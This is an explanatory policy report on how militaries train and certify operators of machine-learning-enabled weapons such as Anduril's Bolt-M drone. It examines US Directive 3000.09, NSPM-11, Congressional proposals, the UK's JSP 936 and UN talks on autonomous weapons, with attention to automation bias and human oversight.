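# Training and certifying operators of machine-learning-enabled weapon systems

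## What operators of learned weapons do and how militaries train them

A machine-learning-enabled (ML-enabled) weapon system uses a learned model to help detect, classify, track, prioritise or engage targets. A learned model is software whose behaviour engineers fit to example data instead of specifying it with rules. To make a model that recognises military trucks, engineers gather thousands of images, label the trucks in them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output mostly matches the labels.

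Operators run the weapon or the platform that carries it. Commanders authorise or direct its use and set limits on that use. Both need to know when the model is likely to be wrong. Armed forces have well-established methods for training and certifying people to use equipment, and they now have to apply those methods to machine-learning software.

Weapons that can pick their own targets are much older than machine learning. The US Navy's Aegis, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, and the US Army's similar ground-based system, Patriot, run on conventional IF-THEN code. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on autonomous weapons by the policy group ARI, contrasts that code with learned models. Engineers can in principle specify everything the older code will do, and after an accident they can trace why it behaved as it did. They cannot reliably predict how a learned model will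 behave in conditions its training data did not cover.

### One engagement, from image to strike

The Bolt-M is a small four-rotor drone with a warhead, made by the American company Anduril. The US Marine Corps has ordered more than 600 under a $23.9 million contract, as part of a programme to give infantry rifle squads a precision weapon they can carry. Dan Leighton, the Anduril manager responsible for it, said in TWZ's *Inside Anduril’s Bolt-M Kamikaze Drone Program* (2026) that the software is meant to leave the operator four decisions: where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike. This is the manufacturer's account of its own product, but the four decisions are a useful outline of the operator's role.

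Leighton recounted a scenario that a Marine had described to the company. A squad hears that a vehicle is coming towards it, and then the vehicle turns off the road into cover about five kilometres away. Someone takes a drone out of a backpack and launches it. The operator chooses where to look by setting a route, which the drone flies on its own. A commander has already had a chance to refuse, because the rules of engagement determine whether the squad may strike or only watch.

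The drone's camera works in visible light and infrared. An onboard computer can identify typical battlefield objects in the images, according to Live Science's *Defense startup developing AI-powered 'kamikaze drones' for the U.S. Marines*. Detection software of this general type gives each object it detects a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and a detection threshold determines which objects appear on the screen. If the threshold is 0.6, a shape that scores 0.7 appears in a box marked "vehicle", but one that scores 0.5 does not appear.

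This leads to two kinds of error. A false alarm is a detection where there is no target, such as a box marked "armoured vehicle" around a farm trailer. A miss is a target with no detection, such as a truck under camouflage netting that gets no box. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would show more of the netted trucks but also more of the trailers, and raising it would show fewer of both. For a given model, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

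False alarms are easier to catch than misses because they appear on the screen, where the operator can zoom in and reject them. An operator will find a miss only by continuing to search the raw picture. To judge whether a screen with no detections means there are no targets, the operator needs to know roughly how the threshold is set and what the model tends to miss.

The main check in the sequence is the operator's decision about what to follow. The operator can draw a box around anything visible, whether or not the software has marked it, and the drone will track that object. The operator can also switch to a more pressing threat if one turns up, as TWZ's *Bolt-M Aims To Make Kamikaze Drone Attacks More User Friendly, Effective* describes. These controls let the operator correct the software's misses and false alarms, but automation bias may keep the operator from doing so. Automation bias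 is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, an operator might accept the label "armoured vehicle" although the infrared picture shows no warm engine and the object has a tow bar. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors.

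The operator's mental model, a working picture of what the system does and where it fails, is part of the protection against this. An operator who has watched the software confuse trailers with armoured vehicles is more likely to double-check a detection in a farmyard than one who has only seen it succeed.

Next the operator chooses how far away the drone should wait and the angle from which it should attack. The drone meanwhile keeps following the target, even when something briefly hides it from view, which gives the operator time to look again or ask a commander. Tracking also adds a new risk, because the software can lose one vehicle behind trees and pick up a different one on the far side. If the target now looks civilian, Leighton said, the operator can fly the drone home, disarm it and put it back in the backpack.

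The last decision is when to strike, and the operator may have little time to reverse it. Anduril's launch announcement, reprinted as *Anduril Unveils Bolt & Bolt-M Drones*, describes onboard guidance that continues to the target even if the drone loses its connection with the operator. The operator may still be able to call off the attack while the link holds, but not once jamming or terrain cuts it.

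One person may make all four decisions with a Bolt-M. In Ukraine the work is usually more divided. Pilots there fly first-person-view drones by watching the drone's camera feed. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the team for a single strike with such a drone at three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. A larger team creates more chances for someone to object. But the commander may be relying on what the sensor operator reports, and the sensor operator on what the software has marked.

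Anduril promotes the Bolt-M partly on the grounds that its operators need less training. Leighton argued that a cheap first-person-view drone needs a talented pilot at the controls throughout, whereas some of the people who tried the Bolt-M during the Marine Corps trials came straight from the stock room. Software that flies the aircraft shortens the time it takes to learn to fly it, but helps much less with judging whether the box is around the right object. A person who can launch the weapon after a short lesson may make that judgement with very little experience of the model's mistakes.

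### Choosing targets, supervising, and setting limits beforehand

Operators take part in more or less of this sequence depending on the type of weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) sorts weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by the sophistication of the technology.

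A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Examples include the Bolt-M, when used as described above, and some "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves on a target that a person picked. The operator chooses the target, but software may still find, identify and prioritize the candidates, so a learned model can do most of the searching in a weapon that counts as semi-autonomous.

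An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. In the operator-supervised version, a person watches and can stop it. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, for example, engages incoming threats unless the crew steps in. The crew watches for long periods and then has perhaps a few seconds to decide whether the machine has made a mistake. The US Army engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) attributes Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Training and procedure appear to matter a good deal. Kahn and colleagues compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concluded that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways, depending on their doctrine, training and certification.

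Real examples of autonomous weapons that work without supervision are harder to identify. CSIS describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous, yet also holds that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, and treats the V2U as the closest anyone has come. The operator of such a weapon does all their work before the engagement begins, deciding whether to launch and setting the area, the time window and the kinds of target. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing autonomous systems (2025) lists the lack of continuous control by a human operator as a key challenge. Operators have to apply any knowledge of the model's errors when they plan the mission. Someone who knows that the model confuses buses with missile carriers can draw the search area to avoid a bus route, but cannot reject a bus as a target when one appears.

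Whether a weapon is autonomous is separate from whether it uses machine learning. Patriot can fire without a person selecting the target, and according to ARI it runs on conventional code. The Bolt-M's operator chooses the target, possibly from those that detection software has marked.

The categories are also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS wants the definition to cover command software that selects targets and directs other weapons. If the Pentagon agreed, a staff officer working through a list of machine-generated targets would arguably become a weapon system operator and need training as one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons.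 The deadline passed in early September, but no update had been made public by early December.

### How militaries train and certify people

Military training usually goes in stages, though their names and details differ between services and weapons. First, soldiers take an individual course on the equipment, where they learn its parts, normal operation and common faults, and the drill for each fault. Next, the people who will work the weapon together train as a crew. They practise dividing the job, so that everyone knows who watches the display, who speaks to the commander and which word stops an attack. Several crews then take part in a unit exercise, operating as part of a larger force under their real commanders and against people playing the enemy. This is often the first time a crew has to use the weapon while tired and distracted, with poor communications.

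Qualification is the finding that a person or crew has met a set standard on a set task. Currency is the rule that a qualification lapses unless its holder practises or retests within a set time. Under a six-month rule, a gunner who last fired in January is no longer current in August, even if the January score was high. The rule is based on the assumption that a gunner's skill fades over time while the gun stays the same.

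For drones and robots, the US military is still settling who should go through these stages. Vincent obtained a memo of 30 November 2026 from the team setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that it gave 4 December as the target date for directing the services on career fields and ratings (Navy job specialties) for robotics. A career field determines which courses people attend and how long they stay in the work. The Bolt-M, by contrast, is going to rifle squads, whose members have many other things to stay current on.

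Certifying a crew is different from certifying a system. To certify a system, testers establish whether a particular configuration of hardware and software works as intended in realistic conditions and is acceptably safe. Crew certification is a formal finding that named operators are trained and fit to use a given system. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for testing the system, testing it further after changes, and certifying that operators have been trained.

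Testing a system and certifying its operators depend on each other. The Department of Defense's manual for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), has testers evaluate the model together with the human-machine team. A good result holds for operators who are about as well trained as those who took part. Likewise, a crew's certificate records that its members could handle the system they trained on, but it is weak evidence that they can handle a system that now behaves differently.

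### Errors that are hard to list and that change

Ordinary training assumes that instructors can describe how equipment behaves and that its behaviour will not change. A rifle, for example, jams in a small number of known ways. The manual lists them, the instructor demonstrates each one, and the soldier practises the remedy until it is automatic. The drill still works the next year because the rifle has not changed.

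Instructors have no such list for a learned model. The Pentagon's developmental test office acknowledges in its manual, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. One reason it gives is that a model's performance often depends heavily on the surrounding system and the operating conditions, in ways that are difficult to anticipate. A common form of this problem is distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use differ from the data engineers used to build and test it. A detector trained on summer photographs of vehicles in open country may do badly in a snow-covered forest. The manual calls for independent test data that include examples unlike the training data. This helps, but testers can include only conditions that they think of and can collect or simulate, and an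 enemy will look for others.

The list would also change. A model version is one particular fitted state of the model, and engineers produce a new version when they retrain it on new images. The Department of Defense tells testers to allow for the possibility that repeated training on the same inputs will yield different models, and to consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model to run on another platform.

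Suppose version 1 of a detector misses trucks under netting, so its crews learn to search treelines by eye. Version 2 finds the netted trucks and scores better overall, but it labels snow-covered tractors as armoured vehicles, which version 1 never did. The screen and controls look the same, so even crews who are qualified and current could keep searching treelines unnecessarily and trusting the detector's labels in snow, where it now makes mistakes.

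Learned weapons differ from older ones only in degree. Patriot crews did not read the source code, and the deaths in 2003 happened even though that code could in principle be fully specified. Engineers also change conventional software, sometimes with effects they did not foresee. But engineers who change a rule can tell instructors which rule they changed. After retraining a model, they can supply new test scores and a sample of new mistakes, and instructors have to work out from these what crews should now do differently.

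## What US policy requires of operator training

The main US rule on training people to operate these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in January 2023. The White House set a 90-day deadline for updating it, which passed on 3 September 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still showed the 2023 edition in mid-August, and no newer one was public by 6 December. The department may have signed one without releasing it. Congress is also considering putting parts of the directive into law.

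The 2023 directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, whether or not they contain a learned model, and adds some duties for systems that use AI. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms, or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

These exclusions affect who must be trained under the directive. For example, the directive does not require anyone to certify the crew of an unarmed reconnaissance drone whose detector marks vehicles for an artillery battery, even though the detector's mistakes can misdirect artillery fire. If the drone carries a weapon, the directive covers its crew. The directive appears to exclude a small attack drone that a pilot steers all the way into its target, but it would cover that drone as a semi-autonomous weapon if software took over the final approach.

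### Who has to train whom

The training duties appear in several parts of the directive. In the table, "the services" means the secretaries of the military departments, the commander of US Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies. "Three senior officials" means the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

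| Clause | Who is responsible | Duty | For whom and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a(1) | No named official | Establish training, doctrine and tactics for each system | Users of the system; no date |
| 1.2.a(3) | No named official | Make displays and controls understandable to trained operators, with clear feedback on the system's status | Operators; no date |
| 2.4 | Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness | Set policy for individual and collective training, and oversee it | Military personnel, units and staffs; continuing |
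| 2.9.b(6) | The services | Design understandable interfaces, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Operators; during design |
| 2.9.b(7) | The services | Certify that operators have had training in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics | Operators; no date or interval |
| 2.9.b(8) | The services | Establish training in how the autonomy works and what its limits are, and review that training periodically | Operators and commanders; no fixed interval |
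| 2.10.a | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Develop and implement joint training | Forces from different services; no date |
| 2.12.a | Combatant commanders, who direct forces in a region or for a particular function | Use each weapon consistently with its testing, certification and operator training | Whenever they use it |
| 4.1.d(1) | Three senior officials | Verify a demonstration that training and the rest of the system allow human judgment | Operators and commanders; before fielding |
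| 4.1.d(4) | Three senior officials | Verify that adequate training is available, that someone reviews it periodically, and that operators and commanders use it | Operators and commanders; before fielding |
| 4.1.d(5) | Three senior officials | Verify that trained operators can readily understand the interface | Operators; before fielding |

The services do most of the practical work, writing the courses and certifying the people who take them. Training appears in a directive about weapon design because clause 1.2.a(1) treats it, along with testing, as a source of "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, keep its engagements within the intended time and area, and withstand an enemy's countermeasures. The directive's definition of a failure likewise includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines.

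The certification duty in 2.9.b(7) covers operators only. The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so a commander who authorises a strike without operating either may not qualify. Clause 2.9.b(8) requires training that teaches commanders the system's limitations, but nobody has to certify that a particular commander understands them. This gap matters most for a weapon that works without supervision, because no operator can compensate for badly set limits.

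Clause 2.12.a requires commanders to use a weapon in a manner consistent with its operators' training. A commander might want to use a vehicle detector in a crowded city after its operators learned to use it in open desert. The directive has no procedure for deciding whether the city is too different, so the answer depends on how precisely the service recorded what the course covered.

The interface clauses also depend on training, because they require an interface that a *trained* operator can understand. A cluttered display might pass if every operator has spent two weeks learning to read it. If the service later cuts the course to two days, the basis for approving the display has changed.

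For weapons that use AI, the directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles. The "traceable" principle comes closest to requiring knowledge of the model itself. It calls for relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", its development and how to use it. The directive does not specify which personnel are relevant or how much understanding is appropriate, so a service could reasonably decide that an engineer needs to know how the training images were collected, while an operator needs to know only that few of them showed snow.

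### Certifying training and demonstrating that it works

Clauses 2.9.b(7) and 4.1.d(1) have almost the same aim but require different evidence. Both concern people exercising "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and using the weapon with appropriate care under the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

Under 2.9.b(7), a service certifies that operators "have been trained" for this purpose. It has grounds to do so if they completed a course covering the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. The clause does not require anyone to watch them make a decision.

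Under 4.1.d(1), the three senior officials verify before fielding that the system's training, capabilities, interfaces, doctrine and tactics, taken together, have "been demonstrated" to allow human judgment.

Suppose a detector often labels farm trailers as armoured vehicles. Forty marines take a two-day course that includes a slide about trailers, and the service certifies them all. To find out whether the course works, testers could show some of the marines a camera feed with trailers in it and count how many false labels they reject. If the marines accept most of the false labels, the testers have good evidence that the course does not work, even though the marines have been trained.

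The directive does not require a trial like this or define "demonstrated", so the officials could accept weaker evidence, such as an exercise with a few hand-picked crews. The clause still gives them a reason to ask for results as well as attendance records.

The two checks also happen at different times. The officials verify the demonstration before fielding, and again only if a later change is large enough to require a new review, while certification must continue as new operators arrive. A weapon could therefore pass its review with well-prepared crews and later go to people who have taken a much shorter course. Clause 4.1.d(4) partly addresses this risk by also requiring the officials to find that training is available and in use, but they make that finding before fielding too.

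"Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to testing, exercises or experiments. The definition covers prototypes, so a service cannot avoid review by calling an operational weapon a prototype. However, a service can give soldiers the weapon during an exercise without completing the fielding review.

### Weapons that skip the review

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. The services must still test them, establish training and certify the operators, and combatant commanders must still use them consistently with that training. But no senior official has to verify under 4.1.d(1) that the training allows human judgment.

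The exemption removes the stronger check on training from a class of weapons whose operators may rely heavily on a model's labels. Automation bias weakens what is probably the reason for the exemption, that an operator who picks each target is already a safeguard. An operator who accepts nearly every label adds little independent judgment to the choice of targets.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and is therefore exempt from review, can depend partly on how well its operators have been trained. The directive counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous even though they lock on to a target after launch. These missiles qualify because operators follow tactics meant to ensure that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If an operator launches too early or from the wrong direction, the seeker may find something else.

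An operator may select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but naming a general class does not count as selecting a target. A drone that can carry out an order to attack any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous under the directive.

Three groups of autonomous weapons skip the senior review as well:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging materiel targets (equipment, as opposed to people)
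- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets.

Patriot and Aegis, in their missile-defence role, appear to belong to the exempt group of weapons that defend installations and crewed platforms. A new weapon of that type, with a learned model added, could be fielded without the senior review of whether its training works, even though Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The arguments for the exemption include that these defences face attacks too fast for a person to select every target, and that armed forces have long experience with them. But that experience gives less assurance about a new classifier than about the older code.

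Under clause 4.2, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of four senior officials requests it. The waiver can remove the need for approval both before development and before fielding, including the three training checks in 4.1.d. The services must still test the weapon, establish training and certify operators, because other parts of the directive impose those duties. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require the missed review to be completed later. In an urgent case, the remaining safeguard on training is the service's own certificate, issued when the service is probably under pressure to send the weapon quickly.

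### What the directive leaves to the services

The directive sets no minimum number of training hours and no test or pass mark. The services must periodically review the training, but the directive does not require individual operators to be retested at set intervals. It does not specify who signs a certificate, whether the certificate must name each operator, or what would cancel it. It has rules on retesting and reviewing modified weapons, but none of them makes an operator's certificate lapse when the model changes.

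It also does not explicitly require teaching operators about confidence scores. One service could treat the scores as part of a system's "capabilities" and "limitations", and teach operators that when a particular detector gives a score of 0.9 at dusk, its identification is correct only seven times in ten. Another could teach operators only that the box turns green above a certain score.

Two different programmes could both support a certificate under 2.9.b(7). In one, operators attend a two-hour briefing and sign a form. In the other, they spend a week working with recorded model errors, pass a practical test and repeat it every year. An outsider who knew only that the operators were certified could not tell which programme they had completed.

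This flexibility is defensible because one directive has to cover both a warship's missile defences and a drone in a marine's backpack. A fixed number of training hours would be too low for one or too high for the other, and a detailed list of topics would go out of date quickly. A department-wide rule could avoid these problems by requiring each service to set a standard for each weapon, record who met it and state when it expires, but the directive does not require this either.

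### How much changed between 2012 and 2023

The directive first appeared in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported that month that it aimed to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Its list of possible causes of failure already included human error and failed interaction between humans and machines. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 edition drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the practical meaning is much the same.

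The 2023 edition also keeps the older rule that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The department did not adopt its AI principles, including the one about understanding the technology, until 2020. They widen what a service might choose to teach, but they do not set a measurable standard for certification.

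Breaking Defense quoted a description of the directive's 2023 edition as "not a major policy change". By this account, the directive sets requirements for weapons but does not ban any particular one. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who worked on the revision, told the publication in 2022 that the directive's basic approach was still sound.

Critics have focused on how little outsiders can check. Both the certificate and the demonstration aim at "appropriate levels of human judgment." The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this standard has never been clearly defined. The phrase has to cover both an operator with ten minutes to study a truck and a crew with a few seconds to stop a missile launch, so some vagueness is hard to avoid. Published examples of what the department has accepted as appropriate would help,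 but the department stayed quiet when DefenseScoop (2023) asked over several months how it was carrying out its reviews. Without such examples, it is difficult to know whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon because its operator training was inadequate.

### The 2026 presidential memorandum

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. The memorandum orders the update and also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year to keep up with AI. The 2012 and 2023 editions were more than ten years apart. An annual review would give officials regular chances to add or remove training requirements.

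The memorandum does not specify what the new directive should require of operators. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and also for rigorous testing and reliable, controllable AI. The effect on training depends on which existing checks the Pentagon regards as unnecessary. If the Pentagon kept the services' certificates but dropped the review before fielding, the directive would still require trained operators, but senior officials would no longer have to verify that the training allows operators to exercise judgment.

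Two other provisions concern training more directly. One gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to develop and implement a national security AI curriculum. The curriculum is meant to teach relevant personnel to use AI in line with official guidance and to keep them informed about what current AI can and cannot do. This general knowledge could help a commander ask better questions about a weapon, but an operator also needs to know which vehicles a particular detector confuses.

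The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon enforces this for weapons, a supplier could not replace a detector with one that makes new mistakes without telling the government. However, the memorandum does not require the government to inform crews of the change or retrain them.

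A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried update. He asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). The questions covered friendly fire, harm to civilians, manipulation by adversaries and whether allies had been briefed. One was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm.

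None of the six was specifically about operator courses or certificates, but Gallego also asked about safeguards under any revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit human judgement. The letter covered AI that recommends targets as well as weapons. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so the letter's scope includes staff whose training the directive may not cover.

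The deadline for the update also prompted arguments about what the Pentagon should focus on. Tan wanted it to update its existing definitions instead of starting again. *Trump’s AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner comment piece from the week the deadline expired, argued for building human control into the weapons themselves. Built-in controls would help an operator who knows that something is wrong, but an operator who has accepted a false label would see no reason to press a stop button.

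### Proposals in Congress

Congress can use the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets US defence policy, to turn a Pentagon policy into law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its draft for fiscal 2027 on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), one day before the president signed NSPM-11. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft included steps to build a workforce that understands AI better, but objected that it did not strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons.

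Meanwhile, by Just Security's count, five senators had introduced bills on military AI in May and June. The Senate Armed Services Committee drew on several of these bills for its own draft, which it sent to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. The Arms Control Association traces the text mainly to a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

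The Senate draft would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the same phrase the directive uses. To make this possible, a weapon would have to let people supervise it, intervene, end an engagement and take manual control. It would also have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

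These are mainly design requirements, but they would add to what instructors have to teach. Crews would need to practise taking manual control and learn to recognise early signs of a malfunction in the monitoring data. After an exercise, they could use the records of target selection to see why the software had marked a particular vehicle. The draft would also set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If training schools had access to it, they could build lessons from real errors made by the systems their students will use.

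The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Trials with representative crews require time, instructors and test ranges, so the cut could leave the office less able to carry out its stronger legal duty.

The two available accounts differ on how much of the directive the Senate draft would make law. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that an amendment by Kelly would codify Directive 3000.09 and effectively override the update that NSPM-11 ordered. The Arms Control Association describes the committee's text more narrowly, as codifying the directive's existing review process. For training, the narrower version would protect the demonstration before fielding, which is part of that review, but not the duty to certify operators,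 which is in a different part of the directive. Unless the final act covers certification separately, the Pentagon could still weaken the only certification rule that applies to semi-autonomous weapons.

In July a bipartisan group in the House proposed a separate bill to put human oversight requirements into federal law, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported. The defence act was still unsettled on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include stronger safeguards. It is unclear whether Congress has passed the act since then. If it has not, it could change or drop either committee's provisions before the act becomes law.

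Congress and the Pentagon may also change who is responsible for training. The Senate draft calls for a robotics and autonomous systems command whose duties would include joint training. The Pentagon is planning its own Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to the memo that Vincent obtained. Its planners were due to discuss "service-like authorities" with Congress by the end of 2026. Under the 2023 directive, most combatant commands only use weapons and crews that the services have prepared. The exception is Special Operations Command, whose commander must also establish training and certify operators. The directive does not assign these duties to the new command, so Congress or an updated directive would have to settle whether it certifies its own operators.

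## What other states and international texts require

British rules on operator training cover much more software than the American Directive 3000.09 does. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to most defence projects that use AI, from personnel software to weapons. Its examples include object detection in surveillance systems, so it covers the crews of unarmed reconnaissance drones, whom the American directive leaves out.

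In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that staff ought to follow as far as they can. In its cover note, the ministry describes the document as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Organisations that cannot yet meet a compulsory requirement are allowed some delay, but they have to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

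### Who needs which training in Britain

Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's large budget-holding organisations has a nominated person who is responsible for ensuring that all staff working with AI are "suitably qualified and experienced" for their role and for the type of AI. Commanding officers and managers who receive delegated authority must also be competent, through suitable qualifications and experience. The ministry offers staff some basic AI training and recommends taking it alongside training for their particular role.

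JSP 936 gives more detail on training "users", who include the people deciding whether to employ a system as well as those operating it. Training should help users understand how the system behaves and what its limits are, so that they can calibrate their trust in it, relying on it more in conditions where it is usually right and less where it is often wrong. Training also needs to include edge cases that put the crew under strain and force them back to "reversionary ways of working", the methods they use when the automation fails. With a vehicle detector, for example, an instructor could run a search in snow, let the detector label tractors as armoured vehicles, and have the crew finish the search by eye.

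This is more specific than Directive 3000.09, which requires training in a system's limits but does not mention practising with its failures. The British passage is less clearly binding, though, because it calls this training "critical" and "essential" but does not use the word "must". The next paragraph, on the training needs analysis (the study that determines what a course has to teach), uses only "should". The clearly compulsory duty comes much later and is vaguer. Staff must receive appropriate training and supervision until they are sufficiently competent. A unit that trained its operators for a week without ever showing them a detector error would probably comply with this rule, though one that gave them no training would not.

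The supervision requirement is useful where experienced people are available. A new analyst can check detections with a colleague at the next desk, but a soldier launching a drone carried in a backpack may have nobody nearby who knows the system better.

JSP 936 requires little specific evidence of competence and sets no test, pass mark or certificate for operators. It makes leaders at every level responsible for keeping their staff competent, and recommends analysing each role to see what competence it requires. When the UK Ministry of Defence published it, no AI-specific role had a set competency profile.

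JSP 936 acknowledges that it can be difficult or impossible to explain an individual decision by a learned model, and relies more on testing how well the system performs. *Principles into Practice*, part of a discussion tool for British defence projects, describes a more ambitious proposal by Roff and Danks for training that would let operators understand how autonomous weapons make decisions. For most crews, learning how well the system performs is probably the more practical aim. An operator can learn, for example, that a detector often mistakes trailers for armoured vehicles in farmyards, even without knowing why it made a particular mistake.

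### Who is accountable, and what happened to Part 2

Each budget-holding organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. The ministry reported on these officers' work in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, every major organisation had appointed one by then. The nominated person responsible for staff qualifications must consult the officer about whether training meets the organisation's needs.

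Under JSP 936, operators are not solely responsible for how an AI system behaves. Senior staff have to identify who is responsible for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the training data. Each organisation's executive board must also send one of the ministry's most senior officials an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. An auditor might reasonably ask for operators' test results, although JSP 936 does not require the evidence to include them.

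Training can also affect how senior the official approving a system must be. JSP 936 bases approval on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. If a project team expects trained operators to catch most of a detector's false labels, it could give the system a lower risk rating and send it to a less senior official. If the operators actually accept most of those false labels, the rating was too low, and a more senior official may have been needed to approve the system.

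JSP 936 leaves much of the detail to a second part, which the ministry planned to develop during 2024. By mid-2025 Part 2 existed in some form but was not public. *Supporting Resources*, a page from the same discussion tool, gives Part 2's title as the "Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit". The title suggests that it mainly covers risk assessment, so it may not contain the missing competence standards either. More guidance has followed in a document that the law firm Burges Salmon calls the AIPH, but its section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when the firm described it.

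NATO may supply some of the detail. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its principles as closely aligned with NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, and reports that the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is developing a certification standard for responsible AI. Certifying the AI would not by itself certify its operators. A British crew that borrowed an ally's detector would still need to learn what mistakes it tends to make. JSP 936 requires the senior officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, but it does not explicitly require anyone to find out how the ally trained its operators.

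### Operator training in the UN talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with separate protocols on particular types of weapon. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons for years in a group of governmental experts. In its 2023 report, the group called for adequate training for human operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It also called for limits on the types of target the weapons can engage, and on how long and over how large an area they operate.

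In 2024 the group's chair introduced a draft known as the rolling text and revised it as the talks went on (the chair's own account is in UN transcripts). The version of 18 December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), contained a fuller training clause. Under it, states would ensure that people understand the weapons' capabilities, limitations and likely effects. They would do this partly by testing the weapons in realistic simulations and partly by providing "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" to operators and to "those in the responsible chain of command".

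Including the chain of command matters most for weapons that work without supervision. The clause also gives training a purpose that an examiner could check, for example by asking a commander which civilian vehicles the detector tends to confuse with missile carriers. But the clause does not require such a test, and the word "appropriate" lets each state decide how much training is enough.

Newer texts have replaced the December draft. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a rolling text from June 2026, a draft final report from July and a revision dated 3 September. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted states to keep the July draft's main provisions. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) identified several as essential, including human judgement and control, testing in realistic conditions, and adequately predictable and reliable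 targeting functions. The paper did not include operator training among the essential provisions or among those the ICRC wanted to add.

The group adopted its final report in early September, after the United States and Russia had secured major cuts. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that their diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of the last day on the text. They removed requirements that the weapons operate predictably and reliably and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack, along with references to explainability and traceability. The final report still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law.

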